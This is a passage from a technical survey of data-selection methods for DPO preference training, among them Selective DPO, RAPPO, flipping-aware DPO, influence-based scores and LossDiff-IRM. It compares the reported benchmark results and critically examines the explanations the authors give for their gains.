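Gao and colleagues highlight a gain of 9 to 16 points in raw win rate, but with length controlled, the gain is 6.7 points for Llama and 12.0 for Mistral. They acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer answers. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because they took the DPO scores from an earlier paper and chose the 50% share after seeing results on the same 805 prompts.

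Others have tried to reproduce it, with mixed results. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained several models with Selective DPO, using the held-out losses released by Gao and colleagues. GPT-4.1 judged the responses, so the scores are not comparable with those above. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the raw win rate.

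| Starting model and data | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4% / 16.8% | 8.9% / 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1% / 4.7% | 3.9% / 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4% / 3.6% | 3.1% / 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9% / 12.2% | 3.6% / 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, other data | 19.5% / 20.3% | 3.3% / 1.1% |

Selective DPO raised the raw win rate in three of the five settings and the length-controlled win rate in two. The raw win rate of 1.1% in the last setting suggests that the training run failed, so that setting is weak evidence about the value of easy pairs. In the first row, which is more informative, the raw win rate almost doubled while the length-controlled win rate fell slightly, so longer answers probably explain much of the improvement.

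Dropping the hard pairs can also remove skills. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Gao and colleagues' Mistral model scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Llama fell from 54.8% to 48.8%, while Qwen and Gemma lost about two points and one point. Gao and colleagues say Mistral's score dropped because mathematical pairs are often among the hard ones, and because the model often reached the right answer but wrote it in a conversational style that the test doesn't accept. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, Mistral's score recovered to 28.6%, which suggests that some of the pairs just past the cut-off were worth learning.

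A pair may also contain a good answer even if comparing its two answers teaches the model little. Pang and colleagues treated the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest rating differences as hard, which is a different measure of difficulty from loss. They trained Llama-3-8B on the other pairs with DPO, then on the chosen responses of the hard pairs with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, which was higher than the 9.4% for DPO on all pairs and also higher than the result of discarding the hard pairs. When they moved about half of the dataset to supervised fine-tuning, the win rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

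### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. They tested three other explanations, all with Mistral-7B and the Argilla dataset.

If the hard pairs mostly had reversed labels, flipping those labels should help. But sorting the pairs by held-out loss and flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not stop performance from dropping when training reached those pairs. The hard pairs might also differ in kind from the easy ones, so that the model forgets what it learned earlier when it moves from one group to the other. One experiment tested this by filling part of every batch with randomly drawn pairs and the rest in order of difficulty, which didn't help. Raising or lowering the learning rate neither prevented nor delayed the drop.

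The result of the flipping test makes it unlikely that most of the flipped pairs had reversed labels, but a large minority could have. Forty percent of the Argilla data is about 2,800 pairs. If a quarter of them had reversed labels, flipping them all would correct 700 labels and spoil 2,100, and the model would probably get worse. The test also can't detect arbitrary labels on ambiguous pairs, because flipping an arbitrary label produces another arbitrary label.

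The hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback than in Argilla, the cleaner of the two datasets. Gao and colleagues link this to known labelling errors in UltraFeedback.

A second experiment, on UltraFeedback, flipped only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong, then trained with ordinary DPO. The raw win rate rose from 12.5% to 13.1% for Mistral and from 15.5% to 15.9% for Llama, a small fraction of the gain from Selective DPO. Label smoothing, which here assumed that each label had a 60% chance of being right, made little difference to Mistral and slightly hurt Llama. These results suggest that clear reversals, at least those a reward model can find, account for only a small part of the harm.

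Some of the hardest pairs do have wrong labels, though. Gao and colleagues gave examples from three points in Mistral's ranking of the Argilla data. In the three easiest pairs, the chosen response is a plain answer and the rejected one imitates an excited, giggling child. About 60% of the way up the ranking, the labels are correct but the tasks need particular skills, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino.

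Two of the three pairs with the highest losses are mislabelled, as their text shows. In one, the prompt asks only for punctuation, but the chosen response adds a long travel essay. In the other, the chosen response is gushing and childlike, and the rejected response is a correct "Yes."

These examples show how held-out loss can find labelling errors. The model learns from many pairs that the childlike style loses, so it confidently predicts the opposite of the label on the rare pair in which that style wins. The examples also suggest that wrong labels are common at the very top of the ranking, with difficult but correctly labelled pairs further down. A cut-off at 50% removes both kinds, so we can't tell from the resulting improvement which kind was harmful.

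Selecting pairs by simpler measures, such as response length or external reward gap, would not have produced the same set. Hard pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative gaps, but the distributions for easy, medium and hard pairs overlapped heavily.

### Larger models can use more of the data

The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models on the Argilla pairs from easy to hard, with ten runs per size. They fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of data used, and took its peak as the best share. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion.

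Wrong labels could also explain this trend, even though the labels are the same for every model, because a larger model may be better at recognising them. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong. If the large model's ranking puts nearly all of them in the last fifth, while the small model's spreads them over the last third, the large model can safely be trained on more of its ranking. The best share would then rise with model size even if both models could learn every correctly labelled pair. Training all three sizes on one common ranking would help to separate the two explanations.

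Smaller and larger models' difficulty rankings overlap considerably. Most pairs that are easy for a smaller model are also easy for a larger one, and most pairs that are hard for the larger model are also hard for the smaller one. A 7B model still benefited from a ranking produced by 3B models, though slightly less than from its own. A developer could therefore score the pairs with a small model and accept a somewhat worse selection.

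### Dropping or softening high losses during training

Selective DPO needs six training runs before the real one begins. Other methods act on the losses that arise during the run itself.

*Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAPPO, a method that drops a few pairs from each batch. RAPPO first divides the reference model's probability of the chosen response by its probability of the rejected one. Pairs with a ratio at or below a threshold, usually 1, are candidates for removal. With a threshold of 1, these are the pairs in which the reference model assigns the chosen response no higher probability than the rejected one. RAPPO then ranks the candidates by their current loss, drops the few with the highest loss, and updates the model on the rest of the batch.

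The first condition protects pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, even if their loss has risen. But longer responses have lower total probabilities, so a pair with a long chosen response is more likely to become a candidate, regardless of its quality. Also, every pair in the first batch has the same loss, so the loss can't rank the candidates there.

On a controlled-generation task with batches of 32, Zhu and colleagues obtained these results:

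| Method | Reward score (higher is better) | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.551 | 6.30% |
| RAPPO, dropping 1 pair per batch | 1.663 | 2.64% |
| RAPPO, dropping 2 | 1.679 | 2.60% |
| RAPPO, dropping 4 | 1.681 | 2.28% |

Dropping 8 pairs reduced the reward to 1.643. With batches of 16, the best number to drop was 2. In both cases the optimum was about an eighth of the batch, far less than the half of UltraFeedback that Selective DPO discards. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and safe answers, the reported helpfulness score was 0.693, 34.8% above DPO's. The harmlessness score was 0.357, 21.0% below DPO's. The paper lists this among the gains, so lower values presumably mean safer answers.

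A gentler approach is to keep the suspicious pairs but limit their influence. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by revising an earlier method, wDPO, which corrected some pairs outright and capped extreme losses. The revision keeps the cap but replaces the corrections with a modified loss that weakens updates that go against the preferences the model has begun to form. It applies this loss to a limited number of pairs, and only after a warm-up period, when the implicit reward gaps have started to become informative.

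The other part is a soft cap on the highest losses in a batch. Late in training, when most pairs have a weight near 0.1, one reversed pair with a weight of 0.98 counts about as much as ten ordinary ones. The soft cap reduces the gradient of pairs above it rather than removing it, as a hard cap would, because some of those pairs may be difficult but sound. *CompassDPO* reports that the method is consistently more robust than ordinary DPO and its main variants on PKU-SafeRLHF with four starting models, especially when labels are deliberately flipped.

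### Estimating the chance that a label is wrong

A high-loss pair is more likely to be mislabelled when labelling errors are common in the dataset. Suppose a pair has an implicit reward gap of −4 and the model's probabilities for the true preference are accurate. If 1% of all labels are reversed, Bayes' rule gives a 36% chance that this one is. The chance rises to 86% if 10% are reversed, and to 96% if 30% are. The same loss can therefore indicate a valuable pair in one dataset and a wrong label in another.

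Flipping-aware DPO builds this reasoning into the loss. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own probability $\varepsilon$ that someone or something reversed the label. If $p$ is the policy's probability that the labelled preference is the true one, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big)$$

and the gradient weight becomes

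$$w = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon}\,(1-p)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. At 0.5 the weight is zero, because the label carries no information, and above 0.5 the weight is negative, so training pushes towards the opposite preference. Even a small $\varepsilon$ changes how the method treats high losses:

| Implicit reward gap | DPO loss | DPO weight | Weight with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
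|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The largest updates now come from pairs that the model gets moderately wrong, and pairs with extreme losses have almost no effect. An older method, cDPO, subtracts a single error rate for the whole dataset from the DPO weight. With a rate of 0.1, a pair with a gap of −4 would keep a weight of 0.88.

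A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon$ for each pair from the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. It uses only the averages and absolute differences of these features, so swapping the two responses doesn't change the estimate. Training alternates between the regression and the policy.

To test flipping-aware DPO, Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, choosing the pairs with a randomly initialised rule based on features of the responses. They trained Pythia-1B, a small model, on a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with large differences between chosen and rejected answers. With 40% of labels reversed, DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 87.0% to 26.9%, while flipping-aware DPO's fell from 88.7% to 78.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with the same share reversed, the win rates were 56.1% for DPO and 68.5%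 for flipping-aware DPO.

These tests suit the method well, because a regression can partly recover a rule based on features of the responses. Accidental misclicks follow no such rule. With UltraFeedback's original labels, which had no added errors, flipping-aware DPO raised Pythia's accuracy on test pairs from 68.2% to 73.1% but did not improve its win rate, which was 66.9% compared with 67.0% for DPO.

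The method also depends on a warm-up, which uses the policy's early learning to train the error model before training starts alternating between the two. With 20% of the dialogue labels reversed, win rates ranged from 53% to 77% without the warm-up and from 70% to 83% with it, depending on how often training switched between the two models.

Bilevel methods learn how to weight each pair by checking the effect on trusted data. *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses a small network to compute a pair's weight from three signals: its DPO loss, the difference between the two responses' perplexities (how surprising each response is to the model per token), and the model's uncertainty about individual tokens. The method takes a trial step of the policy on the weighted pairs, then uses the trial policy's loss on a small set of clean pairs to adjust the network.

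Li and colleagues compared the signals on the same kind of dialogue data, with Llama-2-7B and noise in 30% of the training labels. Accuracy on test pairs was 84.7% with uncertainty alone, 88.4% with loss alone, 95.8% with the perplexity difference alone and 97.1% with all three. They also found that the network had learned to give pairs with a high loss much less weight. It had no built-in preference for easy pairs, so it learned this from the clean data. But with so many wrong labels, most extreme losses probably came from errors, and the same training on a cleaner dataset could well lead the network to give high-loss pairs more weight.

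## Change in loss, over training and between two models

A second loss measurement can distinguish pairs that have similar losses on the first. Measuring the same pair later in the run shows how much its loss has changed, while measuring it under a second model trained on different data shows whether that data made the pair easier. Both can be called a "change in loss", but most of the evidence for DPO concerns the comparison between models.

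### What one training step does to a pair's loss

Training computes the average gradient $G$ of the losses in a batch and moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss $\ell$ of any pair $d$, inside or outside the batch, changes by approximately

$$\ell(\theta - \eta G;\, d) - \ell(\theta;\, d) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;\, d) \cdot G$$

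A pair's loss falls if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the batch's, rises if the two point in opposite directions, and hardly changes if they are perpendicular.

For DPO, let $u$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one's, and $w$ the gradient weight. With $B$ pairs in the batch, the change becomes

$$\text{change in } \ell(d) \approx -\frac{\eta\beta^2}{B}\, w_d \sum_{b} w_b\, \langle u_d, u_b\rangle$$

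In ordinary training, a pair's own gradient does little to lower its loss. One epoch on UltraFeedback's 61,100 pairs takes about 477 steps with batches of 128, and each pair appears in only one of them, as one of the 128 terms in the gradient sum. Suppose all pairs have equal weights and equally long gradient differences, and this pair's gradient difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each of the other 127. Together, those 127 pairs lower its loss 12.7 times as much as its own gradient does, and similar pairs in the other 476 steps lower it further. If the other pairs' gradient differences point in unrelated directions, their effects on its loss mostly cancel.

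A large fall in a pair's loss within one epoch usually means that much of the other data pushes the model the same way. Over many epochs, or on a very small dataset, the updates from the pair itself add up, and the model can memorise the pair.

The formula holds only for small steps. AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales each component of the gradient, so the real step does not follow $G$ exactly. Because $w_d$ multiplies the whole expression, the loss on a pair with a small weight changes little even when its reward gap is still growing.

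### Three invented pairs

The table gives two loss measurements for each of three pairs, with beta at 0.1. The last column shows how much training has changed the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities.

| Loss | Implicit reward gap | Shift in log-probability difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 to 0.10 | 0.0 to 2.3 | 22 |
| 2.1 to 1.9 | −2.0 to −1.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.69 to 0.68 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.2 |

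The pair that falls to 0.10 agrees with much of the dataset. The model may have learned something general from it, such as answering the question the user asked, or it may have learned only to prefer longer responses, because they usually win in that dataset. Either way, the model has now learned the pair, so further training on it will add little. A large past fall in loss is evidence that a pair was learnable, but not that it is still worth training on.

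The pair with a loss of 2.1 started at 0.693, as every pair does. Training on other pairs first raised its loss by 1.4, and it has since fallen by 0.2. The model may be starting to learn an exception to a rule that it first applied too widely. Alternatively, the label may be reversed and the model may be starting to memorise it. Measuring the pair's loss on a model that has never trained on it would help to distinguish these two cases.

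A loss that stays near 0.69 is the hardest to interpret. The two responses may be almost identical, so their gradients cancel. The pair may concern a topic that no other pair covers, or parts of the data may conflict. The model may also be too small to distinguish the responses, or the training run may be too short.

The size of a fall in loss also depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and when the loss is first measured. Gao and colleagues' learned step, which records when a pair's gap settles above a threshold, depends on the same training curve. None of these quantities measures the quality of the data that lowered the loss.

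### Influence: agreement with validation data

To measure agreement with trusted data instead, one can replace the batch gradient $G$ with the average gradient on a validation set. This gives the simplified influence function that Zhang and colleagues use:

$$\text{IF}(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;\, d)$$

The full influence function also includes the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a language model this matrix is far too large to invert, so the paper follows common practice and treats it as the identity matrix.

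Because a dot product is the same in either order, a small step on pair $d$ lowers the validation loss by about $\eta$ times the influence, and a small step on the validation set lowers the loss of pair $d$ by the same amount. A possible shortcut for finding influential pairs is therefore to train on the validation set once and look for the pairs whose loss fell.

Under DPO, a pair's influence is proportional to its gradient weight, so pairs the model has already learned well have an influence near zero. Strongly negative influence comes from pairs that the model gets wrong and whose labels conflict with the validation data.

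### Reducible holdout loss

The same shortcut follows from a different argument, which Mindermann and colleagues made for classification. They wanted to find the training point that would most improve predictions on held-out data, without training on every candidate. By Bayes' rule, and dropping a term that is the same for all candidates, the best point is the one with the largest value of

$$\ell(\text{point};\ \text{current model}) - \ell(\text{point};\ \text{model also trained on the held-out data})$$

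Retraining the second model after every step would take too much compute, so it is trained only on the held-out data and then kept fixed. Its loss on a point is called the irreducible holdout loss. Subtracting that from the first model's loss on the same point gives the reducible holdout loss. Invented numbers for four preference pairs illustrate the subtraction.

| Pair | Current loss | Loss under the held-out model | Difference |
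|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Not yet learned | 2.10 | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| Reversed label | 2.10 | 2.60 | −0.50 |
| Unusual topic | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The pair with the reversed label and the pair not yet learned have the same current loss, but only the pair not yet learned has a low loss under the held-out model. The unusual pair scores low although its label may be correct. Mindermann and colleagues accept this because unusual points matter less for average test performance, but a developer who cares about rare topics may not.

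In a test on CIFAR-10, an image dataset, 10% of the points had random labels. Each method repeatedly picked a tenth of a batch of candidates to train on. Picking the points with the highest current loss led to a final accuracy of 28%, compared with 85% for random order and 91% for reducible holdout loss. On Clothing-1M, a large set of web images with noisy labels, selection by reducible holdout loss reached the accuracy of random order in 18 times fewer steps, averaged over several architectures.

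Picking the points with the lowest loss under the held-out model, ignoring the current loss, reached only 62% on the noisy CIFAR-10 data. This rule, which resembles Selective DPO, avoids bad labels but keeps choosing points that the model has already learned. Selective DPO has less of this problem because it keeps half of the data rather than a tenth and trains on it only briefly.

The fixed second model only roughly approximates the one in the derivation. In a test on handwritten digits, Mindermann and colleagues compared their scores with those of a version that used much more compute, retraining five networks after every step. The rank correlation was 0.63 with a fixed second model and 0.51 when that model was also smaller. The small model still worked well in practice, probably because even a weak model has a high loss on randomly labelled points.

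*No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three sources of extra computation in the method: training the second model, running it once over the whole training set, and computing the current model's loss on extra candidates at every step. Many runs can share the results of the first two, but each run must repeat the third.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, remove the second model. They put held-out examples into the prompt and measure how much they lower the current model's loss on a training example. The argument from Bayes' rule also covers preference pairs, with the DPO loss in place of the classification loss. Within each batch, the example with the largest reduction gets a weight of 1, the one with the smallest gets 0, and the rest fall in between. They report consistent improvements with DPO and two other training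 methods, but note limitations when the model trains on its own rapidly changing outputs.

Learnable information gain, a newer score with a similar name, has no DPO results yet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, study models that train on questions and answers they generate themselves. To compute the score, they fit a small language model to one round of this data and measure how much worse it predicts the next round. They suggest multiplying each pair's DPO loss by the score of its chosen response, but their experiments use a form of reinforcement learning. The score measures how new a text is, so a garbled answer could also score highly.

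### From influence to the loss difference

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data*, Zhang and colleagues apply the subtraction to DPO. The loss difference is

$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell(\theta;\, d) - \ell(\theta_{\text{val}};\, d)$$

where $\theta$ is the current model and $\theta_{\text{val}}$ a second model trained with DPO on validation pairs. If the second model is one small gradient step away from the current one, the first-order formula gives

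$$\text{LossDiff}(d) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta;\, d) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta) = \eta\, \text{IF}(d)$$

The loss difference is thus nearly the same quantity as the reducible holdout loss, but derived from gradients instead of Bayes' rule. In practice, Zhang and colleagues compute it once before the main run, whereas Mindermann and colleagues update the current loss at every step. More importantly, Mindermann and colleagues select the examples with the highest values, while Zhang and colleagues discard those with the highest and the lowest.

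The approximation assumes a single step, but in the main experiments, one epoch on the 12,227 validation pairs takes about 764 steps with batches of 16. Zhang and colleagues argue that the approximation should still be reasonable because DPO keeps both models near the reference model, but direct comparisons with influence are better evidence of whether it is.

### Why they keep the middle

The evidence for the middle range comes from the experiment described earlier, in which Zhang and colleagues split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training on each. They used Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, and repeated the split after each of five epochs of DPO.

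Training on the lowest group raised the test loss. With the highest group, the test loss first fell and then rose, while the average reward gap on the test pairs kept growing. Only the middle group both lowered the test loss steadily and widened the gap.

The average loss and the average gap can rise together, even though each pair's loss falls as its gap grows. Suppose ten test pairs all have a gap of 1, for an average loss of 0.31. If two of the gaps grow to 10 and the other eight shrink to 0, the average gap doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 0.55. The losses of the two pairs with large gaps were already small, so they could not fall enough to offset the increase in the other eight. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result for the highest group as this kind of overfitting to a narrow set of preferences.

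They attribute the failure of high-influence pairs to imperfect validation labels, which make the validation gradient unreliable. They also show mathematically that the measured ranking becomes less accurate as validation noise grows. But a less accurate ranking alone does not make middle-ranked pairs better than top-ranked ones, because under simple random noise the pairs with the highest measured influence would still have the highest true influence on average.

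The size of the updates may also explain why the extreme groups did worse. A pair needs a substantial gradient to have high influence, whereas pairs that the model has already learned fall in the middle group, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Training on the middle group may therefore produce smaller updates. Influence also predicts the effect of one small step, not of several epochs on the same third of the data. The experiment shows that the extreme groups did worse under these conditions, but it does not establish the cause.

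### How well the cheap scores track influence

Scoring the 5,000 pairs by their losses took minutes rather than the hours needed to compute influence, though this excludes training the two models. The losses also give the implicit reward gap, the other score that Zhang and colleagues use.

On the Qwen model, the loss difference had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with influence and a rank correlation of 0.80. On the Llama model, the corresponding correlations for the implicit reward gap were 0.67 and 0.66. The gap's positive correlation makes sense for pairs with negative gaps, which often have negative influence. It should not hold for pairs with large positive gaps, because their gradient weight is small and their influence is therefore near zero.

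For Llama, the Pearson correlation between reward gap and influence had fallen to 0.06 by the fifth epoch, while the correlation for the loss difference fell less. By then the model had seen each pair five times, so a large gap could also reflect memorisation. It is therefore better to compute the scores after a short warm-up than at the end of a long run.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the middle ranges contained the same pairs. The overlap coefficient is the number of pairs in both selections divided by the size of the smaller selection. Each cell gives the result for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, then for Llama-3.2-1B.

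| Selection compared with influence | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss difference | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
| Implicit reward gap | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| Both | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.67 |

These values look high partly because the selections are large. If the larger of two unrelated selections contains 60% of the data, their expected overlap is 0.60. On Llama after five epochs, the gap was almost uncorrelated with influence, yet the overlap was 0.55. The combined score clearly adds information after one epoch, but less after five.

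A more practical test used Pythia-410M, which is small enough to compute influence for the full dataset. Training on the pairs chosen by influence gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 86.2%, compared with 85.2% for pairs chosen by scores that approximate influence and 73.5% for all pairs. The approximate scores did slightly better on the two other benchmarks in this test. For this model, at least, the approximation did not noticeably worsen results.

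### The LossDiff-IRM rule

The resulting method is called LossDiff-IRM, after the loss difference and the implicit reward margin, another name for the gap. It works as follows:

1. Set aside a fifth of the pairs for validation, with the same mix of GPT-4 score differences as the rest. For UltraFeedback, this left 48,908 training pairs.
2. Train the policy briefly on the training pairs, for example for one epoch.
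3. Train the second model on the validation pairs.
4. Compute each training pair's loss difference and implicit reward gap.
5. Keep the pairs that fall in the middle range on both scores, and train the policy on them for longer, here two epochs.

For the two 8B models, the rule kept 64% of the training pairs. The table gives win rates against each model's supervised fine-tuned starting point, with Qwen3-32B as judge. The GPT-4 and reward-model rows give results for pairs selected by the difference between the two responses' scores.

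| DPO training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama, Vicuna-Bench | Qwen3-8B-Base, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 73.8% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 68.1% | 64.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4 scores, 64% | 81.1% | 80.3% | 63.8% | 52.2% |
| Reward model, 64% | 83.8% | 76.9% | 69.4% | 66.3% |
| LossDiff-IRM, 64% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| Pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped | 61.2% | 62.8% | 58.3% | 46.9% |

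The average gain over training on all pairs was 8.8 percentage points for Llama and 6.9 for Qwen across these benchmarks, Arena-Hard and a set of UltraFeedback test prompts. Zhang and colleagues report their gains as relative percentages, which makes them look larger. The method also helped three smaller Pythia models and worked with SLiC, a related loss that stops training on a pair once its gap is large enough.

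These win rates are not comparable with the AlpacaEval 2 results in earlier sections, which use a different opponent and judge. Zhang and colleagues call them length-controlled, but they control for length by limiting answers to 512 tokens and telling the judge to ignore length, not by a regression. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, so its win rates have a standard error of about 5 points.

Training on the dropped pairs gave much worse results than training on the selected ones, but it still improved both models over their starting points on AlpacaEval. The dropped pairs made up only 36% of the data, so a random 36% would have been a fairer comparison than the full dataset.

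### Rival rules, and where LossDiff-IRM lost

Zhang and colleagues also compared their rule with three published methods. CurriDPO keeps all pairs but presents them in order of difficulty, measured here by GPT-4 scores. M_AP selects pairs by combining external and implicit reward gaps. RS-DPO samples new responses from the model and uses a reward model to build pairs from them. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

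| Model and method | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CurriDPO | 74.2% | 75.0% | 74.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama, M_AP | 80.0% | 80.9% | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| Llama, RS-DPO | 76.0% | 84.8% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Llama, LossDiff-IRM | 84.0% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| Qwen, CurriDPO | 61.0% | 62.4% | 54.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen, M_AP | 67.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 66.6% |
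| Qwen, RS-DPO | 64.9% | 74.1% | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen, LossDiff-IRM | 67.3% | 71.5% | 67.2% | 68.6% |

LossDiff-IRM scored highest on all four benchmarks with Llama, but only on Arena-Hard with Qwen. On Qwen, it scored slightly below M_AP on the UltraFeedback prompts, 2.6 points below RS-DPO on AlpacaEval, and 4.7 points below RS-DPO on Vicuna-Bench. The three best methods for Qwen had average scores within 0.7 points of each other across the four benchmarks. RS-DPO trains on different responses, so its results reflect the new data as well as how it selects pairs.

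### What produces the gain

Most of the improvement on the 8B models seems to come from the loss difference. On AlpacaEval, keeping the middle 80% of pairs by loss difference alone gave Llama 84.4% and Qwen 68.1%. Doing the same by implicit reward gap alone gave 77.3% and 63.9%, no better than using all pairs. On Pythia-410M, however, the reward gap alone did slightly better than the loss difference.

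The combined rule beat both, but it kept 64% of the pairs instead of 80%, so part of its advantage may come from stricter filtering. Testing a version that kept 64% by loss difference alone would help settle this for DPO.

Qwen may also have benefited from less training. Training it on the 12,227 validation pairs, with no selection, gave a 67.8% win rate on AlpacaEval. That is 4.0 points better than training on the training set, which is four times larger, and about half of the 7.7-point gain from LossDiff-IRM. Llama's win rate was lower with the validation pairs (73.3%) than with the training pairs (78.4%), so the choice of pairs probably mattered more for Llama.

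Zhang and colleagues treat the thresholds as settings to tune, and tested dropping 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the pairs at each end of each score. As the cuts grew, performance generally rose, then declined as useful pairs were removed. For the Pythia models, they kept between 52 and 64% of the pairs. The threshold tests use the same benchmarks as the main results, so choosing thresholds from these tests would somewhat overstate the gains.

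### Noisy validation labels

The method depends on validation data, so Zhang and colleagues reversed some of the validation labels and repeated the selection. These are the AlpacaEval win rates:

| Validation labels reversed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 68.8% |
| 20% | 81.3% | 69.6% |
| 30% | 82.0% | 69.2% |
| 40% | 80.4% | 68.4% |
| No selection, all pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |

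Selection beat training on all pairs even with 40% of the labels reversed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the middle range being less sensitive to noise. The first-order formula suggests another reason, since ranking pairs depends only on the direction of the validation gradient. When the reward gaps are near zero, reversing a random share $r$ of the labels multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 2r$, so reversing 40% shrinks it to a fifth of its size without changing its direction.

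Reversing half of the validation labels would be an informative test, because they would then carry no preference information. Any remaining gain would have to come from something else, such as the implicit reward gap or the smaller number of pairs. Random label errors are also less harmful than consistent ones, because more validation data averages them out but would not remove a consistent bias, such as a judge always favouring long answers.

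Adding 10,000 validation pairs from either of two other datasets did not consistently improve the Pythia models. The validation set therefore does not seem to need to be very large or match the training data closely.

### Does a pair's value depend on the model?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. This is consistent with the formula for influence, in which both the gradient weight and the gradients depend on the model's parameters. A pair that teaches a small model to follow an instruction may teach a stronger model nothing new.

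The experiments give some support to the idea that which pairs are informative depends on the model. Selecting pairs by GPT-4 scores raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 78.4% to 81.1%, but it left Qwen's unchanged and lowered Qwen's result on Vicuna-Bench by 10 points. The GPT-4 scores are the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models, their training or noise in the evaluation. LossDiff-IRM's selections also overlapped more between models of the same family, such as the Pythia models, than between families.

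However, largely the same pairs were hard for the different models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The findings are compatible if many pairs are very easy or very bad for all models, and the models differ on those in between. A direct test would be to train Llama on the pairs selected for Qwen, and Qwen on those selected for Llama. If the value of a pair depends strongly on the model, both should do worse than when trained on the pairs selected for them.

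Model-dependent scores have to be computed again for each new model. If the warm-up and the second model each take one epoch, LossDiff-IRM needs about a quarter more training than two epochs of ordinary DPO on the training pairs. Scoring those pairs took another 2 hours and 14 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 processor. The method also needs labelled validation pairs, which the final policy does not train on. In these experiments, the validation pairs came from UltraFeedback and had the same kind of GPT-4 labels as the training pairs. A developer who wants a more trustworthy standard would have to pay for better labels.

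## Small implicit reward gaps and the distance to a target gap

LossDiff-IRM, the rule by Zhang and colleagues, drops the pairs with the smallest and largest implicit reward gaps. Qi and colleagues instead keep only the pairs with the smallest gaps. Their rule also takes less compute, because it uses published models to score pairs and needs no extra training.

### Keeping the tenth with the smallest gaps

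The rule works as follows:

1. Take a model that has already had preference training, with its checkpoint from before that stage as the reference.
2. Compute the implicit reward gap of every pair under these two models.
3. Sort the pairs from the most negative gap to the most positive, and keep the first 10%.
4. Train a different model on those pairs.

Scoring a pair takes four forward passes, one for each response under each model. Qi and colleagues scored pairs with LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final and its supervised checkpoint, then trained Tulu3-Llama3.1-8B-SFT with DPO. On Skywork, one of their four datasets, scoring, selection and training together took 83 minutes, while training on all pairs took 126 minutes.

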